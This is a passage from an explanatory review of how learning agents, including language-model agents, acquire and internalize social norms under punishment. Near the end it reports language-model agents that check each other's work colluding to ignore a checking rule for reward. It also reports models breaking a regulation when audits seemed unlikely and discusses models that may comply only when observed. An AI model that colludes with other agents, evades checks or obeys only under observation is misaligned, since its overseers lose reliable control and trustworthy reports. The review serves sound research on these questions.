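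Internalizers also made groups more likely to stay at either high or low cooperation. In one version of the model, groups with more than 20 percent internalizers stayed above half cooperation 96 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for groups with fewer. But groups with more internalizers were also slightly more likely to remain below half, since internalizers stop giving the group any special help when most members defect. Competition between groups made this variation useful because the most cooperative groups spread. In the version where groups live on a map, this helped populations recover from long slumps. Slumps of more than 3,000 rounds made up 33 percent of the time spent in low cooperation without internalizers, and 3 percent with them.

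The internalizers filled gaps in enforcement but did not replace it. Odouard and colleagues report that internalizers had an effect only because the model also included punishment and competition between groups. They never withdrew punishment after cooperation was established, and they left reinforcement-learning agents to future work.

### How a capacity to internalize could evolve

Economic models often assume that people care about following norms and include this concern in what people maximize. *Modelling social norms*, a review of such models, also describes several attempts to explain where the concern came from. In one, *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, Gavrilets and Richerson (2017) simulated individuals who decide whether to join a collective action and whether to punish free-riders. Some groups work together against nature, such as by fending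 off predators, and others compete with rival groups. The capacity to internalize norms evolved readily in both settings.

In simplified form, an individual in a model of this kind cooperates if

η·v > k

where v is the value the norm gives to cooperating, η is the individual's capacity to internalize the norm, and k is the material loss from cooperating after subtracting any punishment it avoids. If v is 4 and k is 1, everyone with η above 0.25 cooperates. *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, which extends the idea to groups whose members fight over what they produce, likewise gives each individual a capacity η. It spreads through reproduction, which depends on material payoffs.

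Valuing a norm therefore brings no evolutionary advantage unless it materially benefits the individual or the group. According to Odouard and colleagues, internalizers succeeded in Gavrilets and Richerson's model partly because groups used fewer resources to punish them. They also note that internalization had a much larger effect on behaviour when there was punishment, and that every free-rider in the model could be punished. In their own model, enforcement was less consistent and internalizers copied the majority, which may be why the number of internalizers fluctuated instead of settling.

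These results give a plausible reason why people might be able to internalize norms, but they concern a different process from the learning in the berry world. Punishment changes which individuals have the most offspring, without raising the η of the individual punished. Researchers could combine the two processes by letting η evolve in a population of reinforcement learners, where each agent's reward includes its inherited concern for the norm. This would show whether selection favours such a concern when agents must first learn what the norm is and how to punish, but it wouldn't show an agent acquiring the concern during its lifetime.

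### Agents with a reward for compliance

The most direct way to build in internalization is to make compliance part of each agent's reward. *Noe* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2021) does this in a simulated town where 400 agents need food from a shop that serves eight at a time. The norm is to wait in line. A Noe agent gets an intrinsic reward of +1, representing a positive emotion, when it follows the norm and −1 when it violates it. Other agents also react to its behavior, and their reactions affect its later choices.

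The researchers compared Noe agents with agents that always obey, agents that face no sanctions, and agents that learn from sanctions alone:

| Agents | Compliance | Deaths | Average wait (steps) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always obey | 100% | 55.3 | 8.95 |
| No sanctions | 22% | 81.6 | 5.45 |
| Sanctions alone | 88% | 169.3 | 2.55 |
| Noe | 99% | 54.0 | 8.95 |

Noe agents established the norm in about 100 steps, while agents with sanctions alone took about 1,500. During that longer period, agents that had not yet learned the norm pushed ahead of those that had, and many compliant agents died waiting. The survivors then had short queues and better average health, so a short wait is an unreliable sign of success here.

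The result can't be attributed to the intrinsic reward alone, because Noe agents also consider the likely consequences of a violation and the mood of those around them, which the agents with sanctions alone do not. Tzeng and colleagues kept sanctions in place throughout, so we can't infer from the 99 percent figure how many Noe agents would wait in line if nobody objected.

A built-in reward should help compliance last after the punishers leave. In the simple berry model, an agent that keeps tasting the forbidden berry without being punished eventually learns that it is worth 4 points. If the agent also lost 5 points of intrinsic reward whenever it ate one, the learned value would settle at −1, and no number of unpunished tastings would make the berry attractive. The agent would still be right to expect a loss, because the loss would come from its own reward.

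But the reward for complying has to be large enough. A Noe agent loses 500 points if it dies and gains only 2 by complying with the norm instead of violating it. On these rewards alone, it should jump the queue if doing so reduces its risk of death by more than 0.4 percentage points.

A later system called Nest has the same limitation, because its sanctions were also left on. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to train Nest agents in a simulated epidemic, where a norm forbids infected agents from entering public places. Agents receive +0.5 for complying and −0.5 for a violation, plus +1 for reaching a goal, such as going to a café, and −1 for failing to. Compared with staying home, an infected agent that goes to the café gains 2 points from the goal and loses 1 from the norm. Apart from any effect on its health, only other agents'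 reactions or the threat of forced quarantine could make staying home worthwhile.

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) also compares agents with and without norms in their reward. The researchers trained two reinforcement learners in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. One received only the task reward, while the other also received rewards for being predictable, for taking account of the other side's values and for recognizing which side had the advantage. Only the second learned to coordinate well, and the researchers conclude that such behaviour does not emerge from optimizing the task alone. This is evidence that the extra rewards help, but the comparison doesn't include an agent that could have learned the same behaviour from punishment.

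Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent came closer to acquiring a motive from others, but only through a mechanism the researchers added. For internalization to arise from ordinary reward learning, an agent would have to start with neither such a mechanism nor any reward for compliance, and still come to value compliance after being punished.

### Valuing punishment without valuing compliance

The CNM's built-in motive leads an agent to punish with the group for the sake of doing so. In this sense the agent has internalized enforcement, but it still complies in order to avoid losses.

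| Agents | Built-in reason to comply | Built-in reason to punish |
|---|---|---|
| Berry world | None | Points for hitting a marked agent |
| CNM | None | Bonus for punishing with the group |
| EMIL-I-A | Stops weighing the risk once the norm is internalized | Punishes without weighing its own loss |
| Noe | Intrinsic reward of +1 or −1 | Reacts emotionally to others' conduct |

An agent can have one of the two kinds of internalization without the other. In the CNM, the bonus for zapping a free-rider doesn't depend on the zapping agent's own conduct, so an agent can keep earning it without ever cleaning. EMIL-I-A agents, by contrast, disregard punishment from an agent that has just defected, so that punishment doesn't strengthen the norm.

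Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that guilt, as well as anger, might make a driver dislike being honked at. An agent with something like guilt would lose reward when it recognized its own violation, even if nobody else noticed, whereas a CNM agent loses reward for a violation only when it is zapped.

Internalized enforcement can make a group look as if its members had internalized compliance. Because the bonus for punishing never stops, agents can keep punishing even when it no longer brings them any outside benefit, and the threat can keep everyone compliant as long as agents remain good at punishing. An observer would see a stable norm with few violations, even though every agent would break the norm if it could do so safely.

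Evolutionary models provide some evidence that a norm of punishing may be important in starting internalization. In *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, Kido and Takezawa found that norms which put punishment ahead of cooperation prompted internalization, which helped cooperation to evolve. If human internalization began this way, people may have come to value enforcement and compliance together. But a group can enforce a norm without its members valuing their own compliance, as CNM agents do.

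One could test for the difference in the cleaning game by letting a trained agent keep a worker's colour after it stops cleaning. Its neighbours would no longer see that it was free-riding, though they would still punish others for doing so. Once a CNM agent learned that it would not be punished, it should stop cleaning but continue to zap grey neighbours for the bonus. An agent with a large enough reward for its own compliance should keep cleaning.

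## Do language-model agents learn from sanctions in the same way?

A language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to continue it. To make one an agent, researchers describe a situation in words, sometimes with a picture, and carry out whatever action the model writes in reply. A berry agent starts without knowing how the pixels relate to its own movements, whereas a language model has already trained on many descriptions of queues, fines and disapproval. It can often follow a rule as soon as someone states it. It is less clear whether the model can work out an unstated rule from sanctions, or whether sanctions have any lasting effect on it.

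### Learning in context and learning in weights

A deep reinforcement learner retains what punishment has taught it in the weights of its network. A language-model agent usually keeps the same weights and adapts through its context, meaning the text it receives before each decision. Its behaviour depends on both:

P(action) = π(action | context, weights)

When another agent punishes a language-model agent, a sentence about the punishment enters its context and can influence its next decision. The agent in effect has a frozen policy and a growing record of observations, so if researchers delete everything that followed from the punishment, it chooses as it did before.

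Sanctions can therefore start and stop working very quickly. In the simple model of the berry taboo, an agent needed 19 unpunished tastings before it preferred to eat the berry. A language-model agent could stop complying after reading one sentence saying that the punishers had left. If its context covers only the last five rounds, it also forgets any older punishment, even if it has never tested whether the rule is still in force.

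Language models may also comply before anyone has punished them. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a supplier for a company. A regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified offer was $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one was $2,800. When the prompt stated the requirement without mentioning a fine, ten of the models complied every time. The researchers then added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Five of the ten still complied every time, but compliance fell to 34 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 48 percent for its Gemma 4.

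Okamoto and colleagues compare this to the Haifa day-care centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine. But the extra text also described enforcement as weak, so the models may have broken the rule because punishment seemed unlikely, rather than because the fine made a violation seem like something they could buy. In either case, the models' initial compliance did not come from punishment.

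### Working out a hidden norm

Li and colleagues wrote 50 arbitrary norms for NormGym to try to keep models from relying on norms they already knew. These are silly rules in the sense of the berry study. Each concerns access (e.g. leaving only by the left door), procedure (e.g. moving only on even-numbered turns), coordination (e.g. queuing in a zigzag) or allocation (e.g. filling seats from right to left).

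A newcomer controlled by a language model joins five to nine scripted agents in a simulated café and has 200 steps to learn the norm while running errands. A red cross appears on any agent that breaks the norm, and at least one scripted agent ignores the norm so that the newcomer can see violations. At each step, the model outputs its best guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess.

The researchers then test the model in new episodes with its last guess as a fixed part of the prompt. It succeeds if it reaches both of its goals without a violation. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so a model that ignores the norm and takes this route will fail. In the café, the success rates were:

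| Agent | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| Best human attempts | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88.0% |
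| DQN, better version | 44.4% | 0% | 0% | 9.1% | 12.7% |

Four smaller models succeeded in less than 4 percent of tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well when the researchers told it the norm, so without that help it failed mostly because it had not worked out the norm. What the models did learn carried over well to unfamiliar buildings, where the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell only to 51.3 percent.

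The human figure overstates how well people typically did, because Li and colleagues report only the best result for each norm. They did this to show that the tasks were solvable. Fifty people attempted two norms each from a set of 25, so about four people tried each norm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have newer models that the researchers did not test, so the best current agents may do better.

### Learning from one's own penalties

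The models' guesses about the norm improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then stalled, although the penalties continued. The guesses improved most after a model violated the norm itself, less after it saw another agent violate it, and hardly at all after it saw agents comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly guessed that agents must not move close to members of another social group. It saw others do so 173 times without a penalty, but dropped the guess only when it received a penalty itself.

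Like the berry agents, the models learn from their own losses, even though the models can see every penalty in the café. People who played the game said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own losses.

The prompt may partly explain why models seem to neglect other agents' experience. It describes the model's own penalties in words, including up to five older ones, but shows another agent's penalty only as a red cross in the image, for one step. The written record of the last ten steps lists where the other agents were, but not which of them were penalized. To test whether models really neglect other agents' experience, researchers could describe every agent's penalties in the same words and keep them in the prompt for the same length of time.

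However, the models did not simply copy what the other agents did. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the scripted agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms and did worse on the other two. It never mistook the habit for the norm.

The models also inferred norms that did not exist. Claude Opus 5 often ended with four or more rules when there was only one, and 43 percent of its rules were unfounded. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian newcomer made a similar mistake. An imaginary rule doesn't lower the score if it never interferes with the task, so a model can succeed in NormGym with a poor understanding of what the group punishes.

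### Training the weights in NormGym

The DQN learners in NormGym, by contrast, learned by changing their weights. Each started untrained and practised one norm for a million steps, 5,000 times as many as a language model had. Even so, the better version succeeded in only 2 percent of tests in unfamiliar buildings. Most of its successes in the café were on access norms, where it only had to learn which squares to avoid. On those norms it did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

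With penalties in force, the DQN learners waited on about 55 percent of steps, and in about a fifth of the tests they waited on every step. The payoffs help explain this. An agent earns 10 points for each of its two goals and loses 20 for each violation and 0.1 for each step. Waiting through a 100-step test loses 10 points, while reaching both goals but breaking the norm twice leads to a net loss of more than 20, so waiting may be an agent's best option until it has learned the norm.

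The researchers gave the better DQN extra points for moving towards its goals. Its task completion rose from 16 to 54.7 percent, counting one goal out of two as half a task. But the extra reward mostly taught it to ignore the norm again, and its success at both task and norm fell to 7.3 percent.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, that is, trained it further on a narrower task. They used 33 of the norms for training and the other 17 for testing. They trained one version both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether another agent's move broke the norm. Its success rate in the full test rose from 0 to 13.7 percent (7 of 51 episodes). A version trained only to choose actions succeeded in one episode, and a version trained only to judge succeeded in none.

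Training on judging alone raised the model's accuracy on moves under unfamiliar norms from 53.4 to 79.9 percent. But the fine-tuned models still learned almost nothing from other agents' penalties when they had to discover a norm. Their training rewards came from a program that checked their answers rather than from other agents' sanctions. The training also did not put the test norms into the weights, so the model still had to learn each one in context.

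### When models can pay to punish

Penalties in NormGym are automatic, whereas *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lets language-model agents decide whether to punish. Seven agents play a game of 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chooses between a group with sanctions and one without, then decides how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's members. If all seven agents are in the same group, a contributor gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it gives.

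Members of the group with sanctions each receive another 20 tokens, which they can keep or spend on rewarding or punishing other members. Each token spent either gives another member 1 token or takes 3 away. A reward therefore leaves the group's total unchanged, while each token spent on punishment reduces it by 4.

Agents using Meta's Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in a similar experiment. But the people punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, while every language model gave more rewards than punishments. Agents using GPT-4o almost never punished and still contributed 13.7 tokens.

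Some reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated much less. Agents using OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and gave 5 or fewer in 69 percent of cases. In their written explanations, they often said that contributing nothing would maximize their own payoff. However, they chose the group without sanctions 72 percent of the time, so the experiment provides little evidence of how they would respond to punishment.

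Not all the reasoning models behaved like this. With a medium reasoning setting, o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions and never gave 5 tokens or fewer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their tests in early 2025, so the free-riding may not be typical of later models. They could also afford only one run each for two of the five reasoning set-ups.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used a game in which agents cannot avoid the threat of punishment by choosing another group. Its contribution rules, including the 20 tokens per round, are the same as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. In one condition, agents can also pay 1 token to take 3 from another member. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

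| Weights (billions) | Last contribution without punishment | Last contribution with punishment | Who received more punishment |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | Little difference |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | High contributors |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | Little difference |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | High contributors |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | High contributors |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | Low contributors |

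Punishment did not raise contributions at any model size, whereas in experiments with people it raised them by about 12 tokens. At three sizes, the agents mostly punished the wrong members, which gave those members a reason to contribute less. Agents using the largest model tended to punish low contributors, but this did not produce cooperation either.

People sometimes punish cooperators in revenge for earlier punishment, but Teo found almost no connection between the punishment a language-model agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. Renaming the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference. The program recorded no punishment when it could not parse an agent's answer, so the agents may have punished more than the data show. Who they punished also varied with the wording, and the largest of these models is small by current standards.

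"Level-k" refers to how many steps ahead a player reasons about others. Teo argues that language models retrieve a fixed level of reasoning for each type of game instead of revising their expectations from round to round. Without punishment, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' usually stayed flat or rose. An agent that barely responds to what others do would also be hard to teach by punishment.

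In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found that agents can also misuse simple forms of peer reporting, in which they report one another's violations. Taking each reporter's record into account made the reporting more reliable.

### Norms from prompts and norms by vote

Two studies from 2025 reported that punishment or shared norms helped groups of language-model agents cooperate, but neither showed that being punished taught an individual agent to comply. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025), eight agents shared restaurant bills in two groups of four. An agent defected by ordering an expensive meal that the others helped pay for. The prompt gave each agent a strategy. "Moralists", for example, ordered cheap meals and enforced a metanorm by punishing those who failed to punish.

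After each meal, an agent compares its score with that of a randomly chosen agent and may adopt that agent's strategy. The probability comes from a formula:

P(A copies B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A))

If B is 3 points ahead, A switches about 95 percent of the time. When the researchers made a punishment take 3 or 6 times as much from its target as from the punisher, strategies that punish defectors replaced the strategy that starts by defecting. When they let the model choose the amounts, the strategy that starts by defecting took over.

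The model followed its instructions accurately, but the formula determined which instructions spread. The prompt even included an instruction for the initial defectors to cooperate indefinitely once someone had punished them. If they had kept ordering cheaply after punishment ended, they would have been following that instruction. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran only six simulations of ten meals each and describe the results as preliminary.

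In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents write their own norms. The agents fish in a shared lake without knowing how their catches affect its future. Each can punish others at some loss to itself, see how well others have done, and propose a norm in plain language. The group then votes, and the winning proposal enters every agent's prompt for the next round.

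When the researchers removed both the vote and the information about how others were doing, groups lasted about 16 rounds, compared with an average of about 21. Voting alone could work well, especially in groups whose members started with selfish beliefs. Those groups lasted about 38 rounds. A norm that everyone can read may help agents coordinate even if few of them punish.

Gupta and colleagues removed punishment partway through, but only in a version with simple rule-based agents that copy successful neighbours. Cooperation among these agents then declined rapidly. The language-model agents could punish throughout, so we can't tell whether they would have kept to a norm they had voted for if no one could punish them. The researchers did notice that these agents tended to stick to their initial beliefs.

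### Would compliance outlast the sanctions?

NormGym does not test this either. During the final episodes, the prompt still includes the 20-point penalty for a violation and a request to apply the learned norm. A model can therefore succeed by trying to avoid the penalty or by following the request. Success with a fixed belief shows that the model can use what it has learned, but not that it would do so without the penalty or the request.

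*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) came closer to a removal test, though it removed a reward instead of a punishment. Pairs of language-model agents that checked each other's work came to ignore a checking rule because this earned them rewards. They usually continued to ignore it after learning that the rewards had ended. Penalizing them did not reliably stop this, but erasing both agents' memories did.

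The weights were the same throughout, so the habit depended on the record of past rounds. It also persisted when it brought no reward, but Cahyono's agents lost nothing by continuing, whereas Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent lost points with every step.

The result may not apply to compliance, because the agents had learned to break a rule. When Cahyono changed the rule to permit what agents had mostly been refusing to do, they stopped refusing almost at once, so they were not simply repeating their past obedience.

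Changing a model's weights might make compliance harder to erase, but it might also teach the model to comply only when someone could catch it. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that training favours this kind of compliance, because training can reward or penalize only the behaviour it scores. A model that always obeys and one that obeys only when observed could look identical in training. *Norms at a Price* (2026) adds that nobody can verify compliance where nobody is watching, and recommends making the most serious violations impossible, which would be more like a barrier than a norm.

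These are arguments rather than experimental results. The berry agents avoided forbidden berries even when alone, but they are only a partial counterexample because, during training, other agents could still punish them later. Whether training produces compliance only under observation may depend on how well an agent can tell, during training, which violations will go unpunished.

NormGym would be a good place for a removal test. The shortest route already breaks the norm, so a model that keeps complying has to give up some time, and researchers could increase what it gains by a violation. They could drop the request to obey from the test prompt and compare several changes:

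| Change before the test | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| Penalties stop without notice | How quickly the model detects and responds to the change |
| The prompt says that penalties have ended but the norm still stands | Whether the model complies without expecting a penalty |
| The prompt says that the norm no longer applies | Whether the model merely repeats what it did before |
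| The researchers delete the record of penalties but keep the stated norm | Whether the model needs reminders of punishment |
| A new model reads the norm but never receives a penalty | How much compliance comes from knowing the norm alone |

The last comparison matters most for a model that tends to obey stated rules anyway. If the penalized models complied no more often than the new model, the penalties would have taught them what the norm was without giving them any further reason to follow it.

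All of these comparisons concern learning in context. To test whether sanctions change the model itself, researchers would have to train its weights while other agents punished it, then remove the punishers and run it with an empty record. They would also need to let it keep learning, as in the missing berry experiment, to see whether the compliance faded.
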